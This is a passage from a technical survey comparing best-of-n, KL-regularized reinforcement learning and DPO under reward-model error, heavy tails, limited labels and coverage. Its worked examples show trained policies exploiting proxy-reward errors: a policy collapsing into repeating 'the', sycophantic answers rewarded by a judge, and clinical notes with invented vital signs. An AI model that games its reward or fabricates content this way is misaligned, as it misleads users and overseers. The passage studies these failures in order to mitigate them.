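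Capping the reward also works in this example. If every reward above 100 counts as 100, the tilted policy at 3.62 nats has β = 0.99. It returns the adversarial sentence about once in 9,900 queries, and its ordinary sentences have a mean reward of 99.0. These results are nearly identical to those of best-of-100. A developer worried about huge errors in the reward can therefore keep using reinforcement learning and cap the reward.

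LawrenceC also compared best-of-n to a quantilizer, a policy that draws at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's responses. A quantilizer has the highest expected reward of any policy that keeps expected harm, however harm is measured, to at most 1/q times the reference policy's. For q = 1%, any kind of harm is at most 100 times as likely as under the reference policy. KL-regularized reinforcement learning is optimal in a different worst-case problem, in which the true reward is close enough to the proxy. The quantilizer's guarantee is better suited to very large errors on rare responses, and that of KL-regularized reinforcement learning to small errors across many responses.

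*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* describes a variant of best-of-n that also targets a quantilizer's distribution, the reference policy restricted to responses whose proxy reward reaches a threshold. Ordinary best-of-n needs a well-chosen n because too many draws can lead to reward hacking, but the variant's performance does not decline as n grows.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

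This problem also arises if the probability of a very high reward falls too slowly as the reward increases, even if the reward model doesn't absurdly overrate any one sentence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

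They prove that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has a mean proxy reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. To construct one, we raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t and scale down the rest. These rewards all exceed t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log[1 / P(U > t)]

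With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ and that c = 1. The construction raises the mean by about 1.5 for both values of t, but the KL divergence falls from 0.08 nats at t = 100 to 0.0017 nats at t = 10,000. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e⁻ᵗ, the mean rises by about 1 and the divergence stays near 1 nat for both values of t.

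If the proxy reward is unbounded and heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every β, so π* does not exist. Policies with low KL divergence from the reference policy can then earn enormous proxy rewards. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies have almost the same mean true reward as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

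Light-tailed errors can be harmless. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then the mean true reward under π* grows without limit as β approaches zero. The weight exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so when V and X are independent, tilting changes the distribution of V as if there were no error.

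Real reward models are never strictly heavy-tailed, because a maximum response length makes the number of possible responses finite and the rewards therefore bounded. In practice, it matters whether rewards look heavy-tailed over the range an optimizer can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards under the larger model. A policy that returned the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out others with higher rewards.

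To test whether reinforcement learning can fail this way, Kwa and colleagues added an artificial heavy-tailed error to the reward, based on how often a response contained the word "the". They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO, adjusting the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. Early in training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its text was mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that capping the rewards would have prevented this, and that their theorems do not establish which high-reward policy training will find.

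A cap can itself distort the objective when true rewards are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Does best-of-n escape heavy tails?

Best-of-n avoids unlimited growth in the proxy reward, but it can still lose all of its gains in true reward. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider rewards whose chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. They prove that the mean proxy reward of best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ) for such rewards. For θ = 1/2, going from 100 to 10,000 draws roughly quadruples (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n does not show severe catastrophic Goodhart behavior, unlike KL-regularized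 reinforcement learning.

The result does not apply to tails that are heavier still, such as the 1/t³ tail above, for which the best of n rewards grows like the cube root of n. It also limits only the proxy reward, and a policy can have a modest proxy reward made up almost entirely of error.

Kwa and colleagues show how this happens when the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Among responses with proxy rewards above a threshold, the mean true reward returns to the reference policy's mean as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy reward is much more likely to come from one very large error than from a high true reward.

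Their simulations of best-of-n show the same pattern. They drew true rewards and errors independently from various distributions, with n from 1 to 65,536, and repeated each selection 100 times. With normally distributed errors, the true reward kept rising with n. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then began to fall in five of six cases, typically once n reached a hundred or a thousand, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has an extremely heavy tail, best-of-n never noticeably improved the true reward.

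Both methods can fail, but a tilted policy can move a large share of its probability to one extremely rare response, while best-of-n can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes such large increases more heavily. KL averages the log of π/π_ref under the new policy π, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the log of the average ratio, so a few very large ratios can dominate it.

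In the million-sentence example, best-of-100 and the tilted policy with β = 7,690 have the same KL divergence, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 3.9 nats for best-of-100 and 11.4 nats for the tilted policy. The best policy under a Rényi limit of order 2 weights each response by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and gives zero weight to responses below it. With a limit of 3.9 nats, this policy returns the adversarial sentence 0.7% of the time, and the mean reward of its ordinary sentences is 82. It does much better than the tilted policy, but worse than best-of-100.

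Zhang and colleagues also used GRPO to train language models on artificially heavy-tailed rewards and under attacks that exploit weaknesses in reward models. Compared with a KL penalty, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the growth of extreme rewards and kept the proxy and gold rewards better aligned.

### A small KL divergence can hide rare harms

Even when two policies are very close in KL divergence, one can produce a rare harm far more often than the other. In the larger numerical checks of *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy. That gap is nearly negligible for common behaviors, since by Pinsker's inequality two policies this close cannot differ by more than about 7 percentage points in the frequency of any behavior.

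For rare behaviors, 7 percentage points is not reassuring. The table shows how much more often a harm can occur if a policy's entire divergence of 0.01 nats goes toward making that harm more likely.

| Frequency under the first policy | Highest frequency under a policy 0.01 nats away | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 in 100 | 2.7 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 38 in 10,000 | 38 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,570 in 1,000,000 | 1,570 times |

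These are worst cases, and two arbitrary policies this close will usually differ much less on a given harm. But an overrated response can cause a similar difference. In the million-sentence example, the tilted policy with β = 21,700 is only 0.0004 nats from the reference policy, yet it makes the adversarial sentence 100 times as likely.

By the same calculation, successful training is only limited evidence that a policy is as safe as π*. With β = 0.1, a policy 0.01 nats from π* scores only 0.001 below the best possible value of the KL-regularized objective, a gap that would be hard to detect in a training run. Yet that policy could produce a particular harm 38 times in 10,000 responses, compared with once for π*. A test of 1,000 responses would find an average of 3.8 cases for that policy and 0.1 for π*.

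We therefore need to measure rare harms directly or find a bound on how much more likely any response can become. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If we know that rewards differ by at most R, we also have a bound for a tilted policy, which can make a response at most exp(R/β) times as likely. With R = 1 and β = 0.25, this factor is about 55.

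### When the shared target is wrong

Methods with exactly the same optimum share every fault in it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is a common example. Shapira and colleagues show that tilting makes sycophancy more common on a prompt exactly when exp(r/β) has a higher average among sycophantic responses than among the others. At large β, this amounts to comparing average rewards. At small β, a few sycophantic responses with very high rewards can determine whether sycophancy becomes more common.

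Suppose that half of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are honest and have a reward of 1. The other half are sycophantic, and 99% of these have a reward of 0, while 1% have a reward of 10. Honest responses have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.1. At β = 5, tilting reduces the share of sycophantic responses from 50% to 47%. At β = 1, it raises the share to 99%. An exact DPO optimum for the same rewards would have the same flaw, since it is the same policy.

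Shapira and colleagues argue that this amplification is small when the reference policy is already confident, because one kind of response is then very rare. This is reasonable for modest differences in reward, but the million-sentence example shows that a large enough error in the reward can make almost any rare response common.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this danger with a 27-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. They restricted the model to two options, the correct answer and the user's, and used a judge instructed to reward agreement. With only two options, they could calculate the tilted policy exactly, without training. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, while the tilted policy at β = 0.25 chose it 37.7% of the time. Because the calculation was exact, limited samples and imperfect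 training cannot explain the increase.

Best-of-n would not have avoided the problem. If the wrong answer had a 3.1% probability on every question and the judge always ranked it first, best-of-15 would return it 38% of the time, which is the chance of it appearing at least once in 15 draws.

The judge's mistakes were also hard to find by checking the original model's answers, since 97% of those were correct. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a simple model of this problem, in which a judge overrates bad outputs that make up a small share ε of the reference policy's responses. If the judge gives bad outputs a reward γ higher than good ones, tilting multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/β). With ε = 1%, γ = 1 and β = 0.1, the tilted policy returns bad outputs 99.6% of the time, although the judge is right about 99% of the reference policy's outputs.

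The proposed remedy, envelope sampling, changes which responses experts label before the final optimization. It considers a range of possible true rewards close to the judge's, each with its own optimal policy. For every response, it takes the highest probability that any of these policies assigns, then rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution gives extra weight to responses that are rare under the policy optimized for the judge. The expert labels then correct the judge on responses that further optimization might make common.

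In the factual-question experiment, 256 labels on the original model's answers left the tilted policy's error rate above 33%. The same number of labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%, below the original model's rate. Labeling every possible answer took about 450 envelope samples, but more than 14,000 from the original model.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method with DPO, training a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it gave high scores to notes with invented vital signs. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes, either from the original model or from the envelope, and trained a model against each revised judge. A stronger language model rated the quality of the notes in place of physicians.

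| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised with the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The optimization method was the same in both training runs, so the large difference in invented vital signs came from the reward.

Better labels help most when the proxy's errors are confined to identifiable responses. A proxy can also mislead more broadly if its errors depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though the reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* looked light-tailed. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the proxy's error is zero for responses with true rewards below −1 or above 1 and normally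 distributed with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from responses with true rewards between −1 and 1. Optimizing the proxy harder with either method eventually leaves the mean true reward no higher than about 1, even though much better responses exist.

Khalaf and colleagues describe how the mean true reward changes as optimization gets stronger under best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and tilted policies. It may rise throughout, fall throughout or change direction once, provided that the average true reward at a given proxy score changes direction at most once as that score increases. When the mean rises and then falls, the safest setting is at the peak, which a developer can find only with some information about the true reward. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses such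 information to choose n or β. The peak generally comes at a different KL divergence for each method, so a limit that is safe for one may be too loose for another.

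## Errors from limited samples and offline preference data

The result that the three methods share an optimal policy assumes unlimited data. In practice, people label a limited number of comparisons, best-of-n draws a limited number of responses per query, and the labeled responses may differ from those the trained policy later generates. Each of these problems affects the methods differently, so the resulting policies can differ.

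### Too few comparisons to learn the reward

With few comparisons, the fitted reward differs from the true one by chance. In the four-response example, suppose that the reward model scores D at 3.5 instead of 3 and gets the other rewards right. At β = 1, KL-regularized reinforcement learning then returns D 41% of the time instead of 29%, and its policy falls 0.029 short of the best possible value of the true objective. If the error is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the shortfall is only 0.007. For small errors,

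shortfall ≈ Var(error) / (2β)

where the variance is taken over the responses of π*. This follows from the shortfall formula, β KL(π ‖ π*), because the divergence between two similar tilted policies is about half the variance of the difference in r/β. DPO is just as sensitive to an error in its implicit reward.

An error affects best-of-n only if it changes the ranking. D ranks first with or without the extra half point, so best-of-4 is unaffected. If the reward model scored D at 1.9, just below C, best-of-4 would return D 11% of the time instead of 19%.

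Large reward gaps take the most labels to estimate, because the worse response rarely wins. Estimating the gap between two responses with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 labels if the true gap is 1, 89 if it is 3, and 88,000 if it is 10. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* notes that the number of comparisons needed to fit Bradley-Terry rewards can grow exponentially with the largest reward.

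Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculate how quickly each method improves with more labels. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features of the prompt and response. The log-probability of a response under the policy is likewise a weighted sum of d_P features, up to normalization. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and both methods optimize exactly. With N comparisons, the shortfall on the true KL-regularized objective is of order

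- √(d_R/N) for reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model
- d_P/(βN) for DPO

Here d_R and d_P are the numbers of adjustable weights in the reward model and the policy, respectively. The rates leave out constants, logarithmic factors and terms for how evenly the comparisons cover the features.

For a fixed β, the DPO rate falls faster as N grows. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO seems to do better with very large samples and reinforcement learning with small ones. But this part of the difference comes from the analysis rather than from the methods. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, and the reference policy has the same form, DPO and reward modeling fit the same logistic regression. Exact optimization then produces the same policy, so the smaller of the two bounds applies to both methods. The variance formula also gives both methods a shortfall of order d/(βN),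 because a typical squared reward error is of order d/N.

Reinforcement learning and DPO still differ when the reward is simpler than the policy class. With 1 million comparisons, 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and β = 0.1, the rates are 0.01 for reinforcement learning and 0.1 for DPO. The optimal policy for such a reward depends only on the reference policy and the 100 reward features, so DPO uses labels to fit unnecessary policy features.

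Nika and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning has the smaller shortfall when there are fewer comparisons than dimensions, as is usual for language models. But both rates then exceed 1 for any β up to 1, and the rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1. The bounds are therefore of little use for a network with billions of weights, unless its behavior depends on far fewer effective dimensions.

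### One label per pair

Preference datasets usually contain one label for each pair of responses, which makes every preference look certain. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze DPO on such data, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. They show that, at any β, the loss approaches its minimum exactly when the probability of every rejected response goes to zero while every preferred response keeps some probability.

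This leaves the rest of the policy almost entirely undetermined. Suppose the only label in the four-response example is one preference for B over A. A policy that returns B once in 1,000 queries and C the rest of the time has a loss close to zero if A is vanishingly rare. B's probability has fallen from 30% to 0.1%, and nearly all the probability has moved to C, which nobody labeled.

A real network shares its parameters across responses, so raising one response's probability also affects similar ones. This makes the worst outcomes less likely, but the loss itself doesn't prevent them. Fisch and colleagues propose distillation, which first fits an explicit reward model, then uses a squared loss to train the policy to match its implicit reward gap on each pair to the reward model's gap. If the reward model scores D 3 units above A, the loss is smallest when the policy's gap is also 3, and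 it rises if the gap grows further. With sufficiently diverse pairs, which need no human labels, distillation has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on that reward model.

The remedy depends on a reward model that gives sensible, finite reward differences between responses. Fisch and colleagues also train against a family of plausible reward models, optimizing for the worst case. In their experiments, distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased.

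### Too few draws per answer

Best-of-n has a different limit, which more labels cannot remove. Since it makes no response more than n times as likely, its KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed log n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, obtain this limit as a special case of a bound for soft best-of-n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence of soft best-of-n is at most

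log[n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−1/β))]

With n = 64 and β = 1, this is 0.97 nats, compared with log 64 ≈ 4.16 nats for ordinary best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues find that this gentler selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

Reaching a divergence of 30 nats by selecting among samples would require at least exp(30), or about 10¹³, draws for every query. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 3 × 10¹³, because its divergence is about one nat below the maximum for a given n. Trained policies can move much further than best-of-n at any practical n. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports a divergence of 69 nats for a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters in a summarization experiment. Matching that by selection would take about 10³⁰ draws.

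Reinforcement learning can move the policy this far because each round starts from the policy the previous round produced. Suppose each round trained the policy to match best-of-4 sampling from its current version. Two rounds would match best-of-16, because choosing the best of four responses, each already the best of four, gives the best of 16 original draws. After 23 rounds, the policy would match best-of-n with n = 4²³, or about 7 × 10¹³, at a divergence of about 31 nats, with each round using only four draws per prompt. Real updates are less exact, but they compound in the same way.

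When a developer compares best-of-64 with a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is 30 nats, the two differ in the amount of optimization as well as in method.

### How reward error limits best-of-n

More draws also give best-of-n more chances to find a response that the reward model scores too highly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for a single prompt. In the paper, ε is the root-mean-square error of the proxy reward on the reference policy's responses, and regret is the mean true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the policy a method produces.

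Regret depends on how well the reference policy covers the comparison policy's responses. Huang and colleagues measure this with a number C, the ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the comparison policy's responses. If the comparison policy is π* from the four-response example at β = 1, C is 2.6. They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below √C × ε/4, however many responses it draws.

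For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and R and n large enough relative to C, they show that regret is at most of order

R C log(R/ε)/n + √n × ε

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparison policy's. The second term rises because best-of-n can make overrated responses up to n times as likely. The mean squared reward error on best-of-n responses can therefore reach nε², so their average error can be as large as √n × ε.

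The best n balances the two terms and gives a regret of order ε^(2/3), compared with order ε for the best possible method. If ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best n is about 100 and the regret is about 0.01, ten times that of the best possible method. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where no choice of n improves on the ε^(2/3) rate.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, weights each response by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, as the best policy under a Rényi limit of order 2 does. It achieves the ideal rate, and its guarantee does not worsen as the number of draws grows. Sampling from it takes on the order of R/β draws, while simulating the KL-tilted policy by rejection sampling can take exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are 10 and about 22,000, although β weights a different penalty in each case.

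In experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-n was clearest with a weak reward model. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The comparison is biased toward the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n.

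There was a theoretical reason to expect small differences. If an answer is either right or wrong, the ideal policy makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n then achieves the ideal rate, up to logarithmic factors. It can fall behind when the comparison policy makes a few responses far more likely than the rest, because an n large enough to reproduce those responses also admits more reward errors.

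### Judging by win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Ved Sriraman and Adam Block (who also coauthored the paper by Huang and colleagues) reply that this criticism depends on using mean true reward. They argue that win rate is the more natural measure when developers have only pairwise judgments, and that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal by that measure up to a logarithmic factor.

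They also measure reward error differently, as the share ε of pairs of reference responses that the proxy and the true reward order differently. A pair tied under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the mean squared error but not ε or the response that best-of-n returns.

The best possible guarantee now has two parts. One is Mε, where M is the largest factor by which a method multiplies any response's probability. The other is the amount of the comparison policy's probability that such a method cannot reproduce:

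E_M = Σ_y max(0, π(y) − M π_ref(y))

where π is the comparison policy. For π* in the four-response example, E₄ is 0.093, because π* returns D 29.3% of the time and multiplying D's reference probability by four gives only 20%. At M = 6, the amount is zero. Best-of-n matches the best trade-off between the two parts if n is well chosen.

The two papers are consistent because the hard cases for mean reward involve rare responses with badly wrong rewards, which have little effect on win rate. Conversely, Sriraman and Block show that a small share of misordered pairs doesn't guarantee a small regret in mean reward. They also show that the pessimistic method can be worse on win rate than a simpler alternative by an arbitrarily large factor.

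One variant of best-of-n targets a quantilizer's distribution by returning a random response from the highest-scoring 1/M of its draws. With M = 10 and 1,000 draws, for example, it picks from the top 100. A developer still has to choose M.

Win rate is a poor measure of rare, severe failures. If a policy gives a disastrous answer once in 1,000 queries, those answers can lower its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however harmful they are. Mean true reward reflects the size of the harm, provided that the true reward does. The optimality of best-of-n on win rate therefore concerns the quality of ordinary answers.

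### Comparisons that miss what the policy will say

More labels for the same pairs do not help if the trained policy starts generating responses outside those pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a good answer, a fair answer and gibberish, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −5. The reference policy returns each of the first two 49.5% of the time and gibberish 1% of the time, and β = 1. Labelers compare the good answer with the fair one as often as we like, but never see the gibberish.

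The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of the good answer's probability to the fair answer's. The loss is smallest when this ratio is 2.72, regardless of how much probability the policy gives to gibberish.

| Policy | Good | Fair | Gibberish | DPO loss | KL from π_ref | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.004% | 0.582 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Gibberish unchanged | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1% | 0.582 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
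| Gibberish common | 1.5% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.582 | 4.42 | −4.89 |

KL-regularized reinforcement learning distinguishes between these policies because it computes the penalty on the policy's own responses. The last policy has a penalty of 4.42 nats, which higher proxy reward must offset. If the reward model scores the gibberish at 0, the same as the fair answer, the optimal policy returns gibberish 0.5% of the time. For the optimal policy to return gibberish 98% of the time, the reward model would have to score it at 9.1, about eight units above the good answer.

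The comparisons don't determine that score either. A reward model that scored gibberish at 9.1 would fit the labels perfectly, and reinforcement learning on it would produce the last policy in the table. The KL term prevents this only if the reward model's scores stay within a reasonable range. Developers can keep them in range by clipping or normalizing them, but DPO has no separate score to clip.

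*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) uses a similar three-response case. It proves that every policy that reinforcement learning can produce by optimizing a reward fitted to the comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss. DPO can also produce other policies, including ones that favor responses outside the data.

Song and colleagues show that this can happen even if DPO's implicit reward is nearly correct on everything the reference policy writes. In their example, the reference policy produces only two of three responses. If β = 0.1 and the implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both, each has exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of its correct probability. The remaining 9.5% of the total probability must go to the third response, which the reference policy never produces, so the KL divergence is infinite. Real language models give every possible response some probability, so the divergence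 is finite but can be very large.

### How much the data must cover

Song and colleagues need global coverage to guarantee that DPO performs well. Global coverage means that no possible policy can make a response more than C times as likely as it is under the reference policy, which they assume supplied the training responses. Every possible response must then have a reference probability of at least 1/C. If a response has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 10%, C must be at least 10²⁰.

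Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, which applies the same limit to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimized policy is at most 2R/β nats from the reference, so the data need not cover responses that only more distant policies favor. For both methods, the shortfall on the true objective is at most of order C times the root-mean-square reward error on reference responses. The local C is never larger than the global one, so the guarantee for reinforcement learning is at least as good.

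The local C can still be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20 nats. A policy that always returns a response with a reference probability of two in a billion has a KL divergence of about 20 nats from the reference, so C could be about 500 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that the local C is reasonably small. Their theorems show that reinforcement learning requires a weaker condition on its data, but not that typical data meet it.

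They also tested whether adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO helps. Their hybrid method, HyPO, trains on the same labeled pairs as DPO and also samples unlabeled responses from the current policy at each step to estimate and penalize the KL divergence. The table shows results for summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
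| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO outperformed DPO without any new preference labels, so part of DPO's weakness came from a lack of control over the policy's own outputs. HyPO's win rates were still below those reported for PPO. With unlimited, fully connected comparisons, HyPO's extra penalty would be a disadvantage, because DPO would already reach π* and the penalty would pull the policy back towards the reference.

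### Better at choosing, worse at writing

A policy can become better at ranking responses it did not generate while its own responses get worse. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models on a fixed dataset of human comparisons of dialogue responses. As the DPO policy moved further from the reference, its implicit reward agreed increasingly often with human choices on held-out pairs, but the policy's win rate against the reference rose at first and then fell.

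Ordinary overfitting would have reduced accuracy on the held-out pairs. But those pairs came from the same source as the training data, so testing on them could not detect errors on the new responses the policy had begun to write. In the three-response example, all three policies would get the same score on a test set that compares only good and fair answers.

In the GRPO run, by contrast, the learned reward and win rate rose together over the range that He and colleagues tested. But close to the reference policy, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at a comparable KL divergence. This is consistent with an advantage from training directly on human labels, as long as the policy stays near the responses that people compared.

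*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports a similar split. Policies trained on fixed data were better at classifying pairs but worse at generating responses than policies trained on their own samples. In the paper's tests, neither poor coverage nor low-quality data convincingly explained the performance gap by itself. Coverage theory explains how offline training can fail, but it may not account for the whole gap in practice.

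### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Online DPO replaces the fixed dataset with new pairs. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt and a judge, usually a reward model, picks the better one. In the three-response example, if gibberish rose to 10% of the policy's responses, 18% of new pairs would compare gibberish with a real answer. If the judge picked the real answers, training on those pairs would make gibberish less likely. A bad response that the policy never generates may never appear in a pair, but it does no harm. New pairs help less in finding an excellent response that the policy hardly ever generates.

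He et al. compared fixed and fresh pairs for the DPO, IPO and SimPO losses. SimPO is a variant without a reference policy. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by GPT-5.2.

| Loss | Dialogue data, fixed pairs | Dialogue data, fresh pairs | Instruction data, fixed pairs | Instruction data, fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 68.9% |
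| IPO | 84.5% | 83.4% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 81.2% | 71.9% | 73.8% |

Fresh pairs slightly lowered win rates on the dialogue data and raised them for two of the three losses on the instruction data. Many of these differences are within the results' uncertainty. The online preference methods and reinforcement learning had nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence, which suggests that fresh pairs remove most of the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning when both use the same reward model.

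Online policies share the errors of the model that labels their training pairs. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their implicit rewards eventually agreed with held-out human choices less than half the time, worse than chance. Having people label the fresh pairs would avoid this problem, but they would have to keep labeling throughout training.

The judge's labeling rule can also cause errors. In He and colleagues' version, the response with the higher reward always wins. No finite gap is optimal with these one-sided labels, so even unlimited fresh pairs would not lead to π*. A simple correction is to sample the winner using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the two rewards.

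Ultra-DPO, proposed by He and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss on human-labeled pairs and adds a smaller term for fresh responses, which it scores with the policy's own implicit reward. It had the highest win rates in their experiments, 87.8% on the dialogue data and 78.4% on the instruction data. With half of the human labels in the dialogue data, it outperformed the offline methods trained on all of them. Its agreement with held-out human choices stayed above 55% at every KL divergence tested, but its win rate still fell when the penalty on fresh responses was too weak.

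## What a network can represent and how it acts on new prompts

Even with unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, training can fail to reach π*, because the network may be unable to represent it. The derivation of π* sets the probability of each response separately, but a network's responses share its weights. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token responses and far fewer weights, so changing any weight changes the probabilities of many responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what happens to DPO when the network cannot represent π*.

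KL-regularized reinforcement learning and DPO then settle for different policies. By the shortfall formula, the best available policy for reinforcement learning is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), averaged over prompts. DPO instead minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) KL(true preference probabilities ‖ predicted preference probabilities)

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(y, y′) is the number of times that labelers compared y with y′. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the network can express. If the true reward lies outside that set, DPO fits the most frequently compared pairs best, even if the policy rarely returns those responses.

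### A policy with one adjustable number

Gopalan and colleagues construct a case in which DPO lowers the true reward despite unlimited, correctly sampled labels. A prompt has three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, which we can call best, middle and worst. The reference policy returns each a third of the time. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

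e^(−θ) for best, e^θ for middle, and 1 for worst

The policy cannot make both the best and the middle response more likely relative to the worst one. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. The middle response wins 73% of them, and matching this rate requires an implicit reward gap of 1, so θ = 1/β. This value of θ also makes the best response less likely.

The table shows the results for β = 1.

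| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Mean reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs middle–worst | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48.1% | 20.5% | 31.4% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 66.4% | 9.1% | 24.5% | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| π*, outside the policy class | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 2.58 | 2.31 |

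Two-stage RLHF, which fits a separate reward model and then applies reinforcement learning, avoids the failure if the reward model can give each response its own score. That model recovers the true reward gaps whatever the mix of pairs. Reinforcement learning then gives θ ≈ −1, which favors the best response. This step cannot lower the mean reward below the reference policy's. The network can represent the reference policy, which has zero penalty, so any policy that matches or beats it on reward minus penalty has at least as high a mean reward.

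The proof by Gopalan and colleagues covers large β, where both policies stay close to the reference and θ is about 1/β for DPO and −1/(2β) for reinforcement learning. The table shows that the problem persists at moderate β. Poor coverage of responses is not the cause, since the reference policy returns all three equally often.

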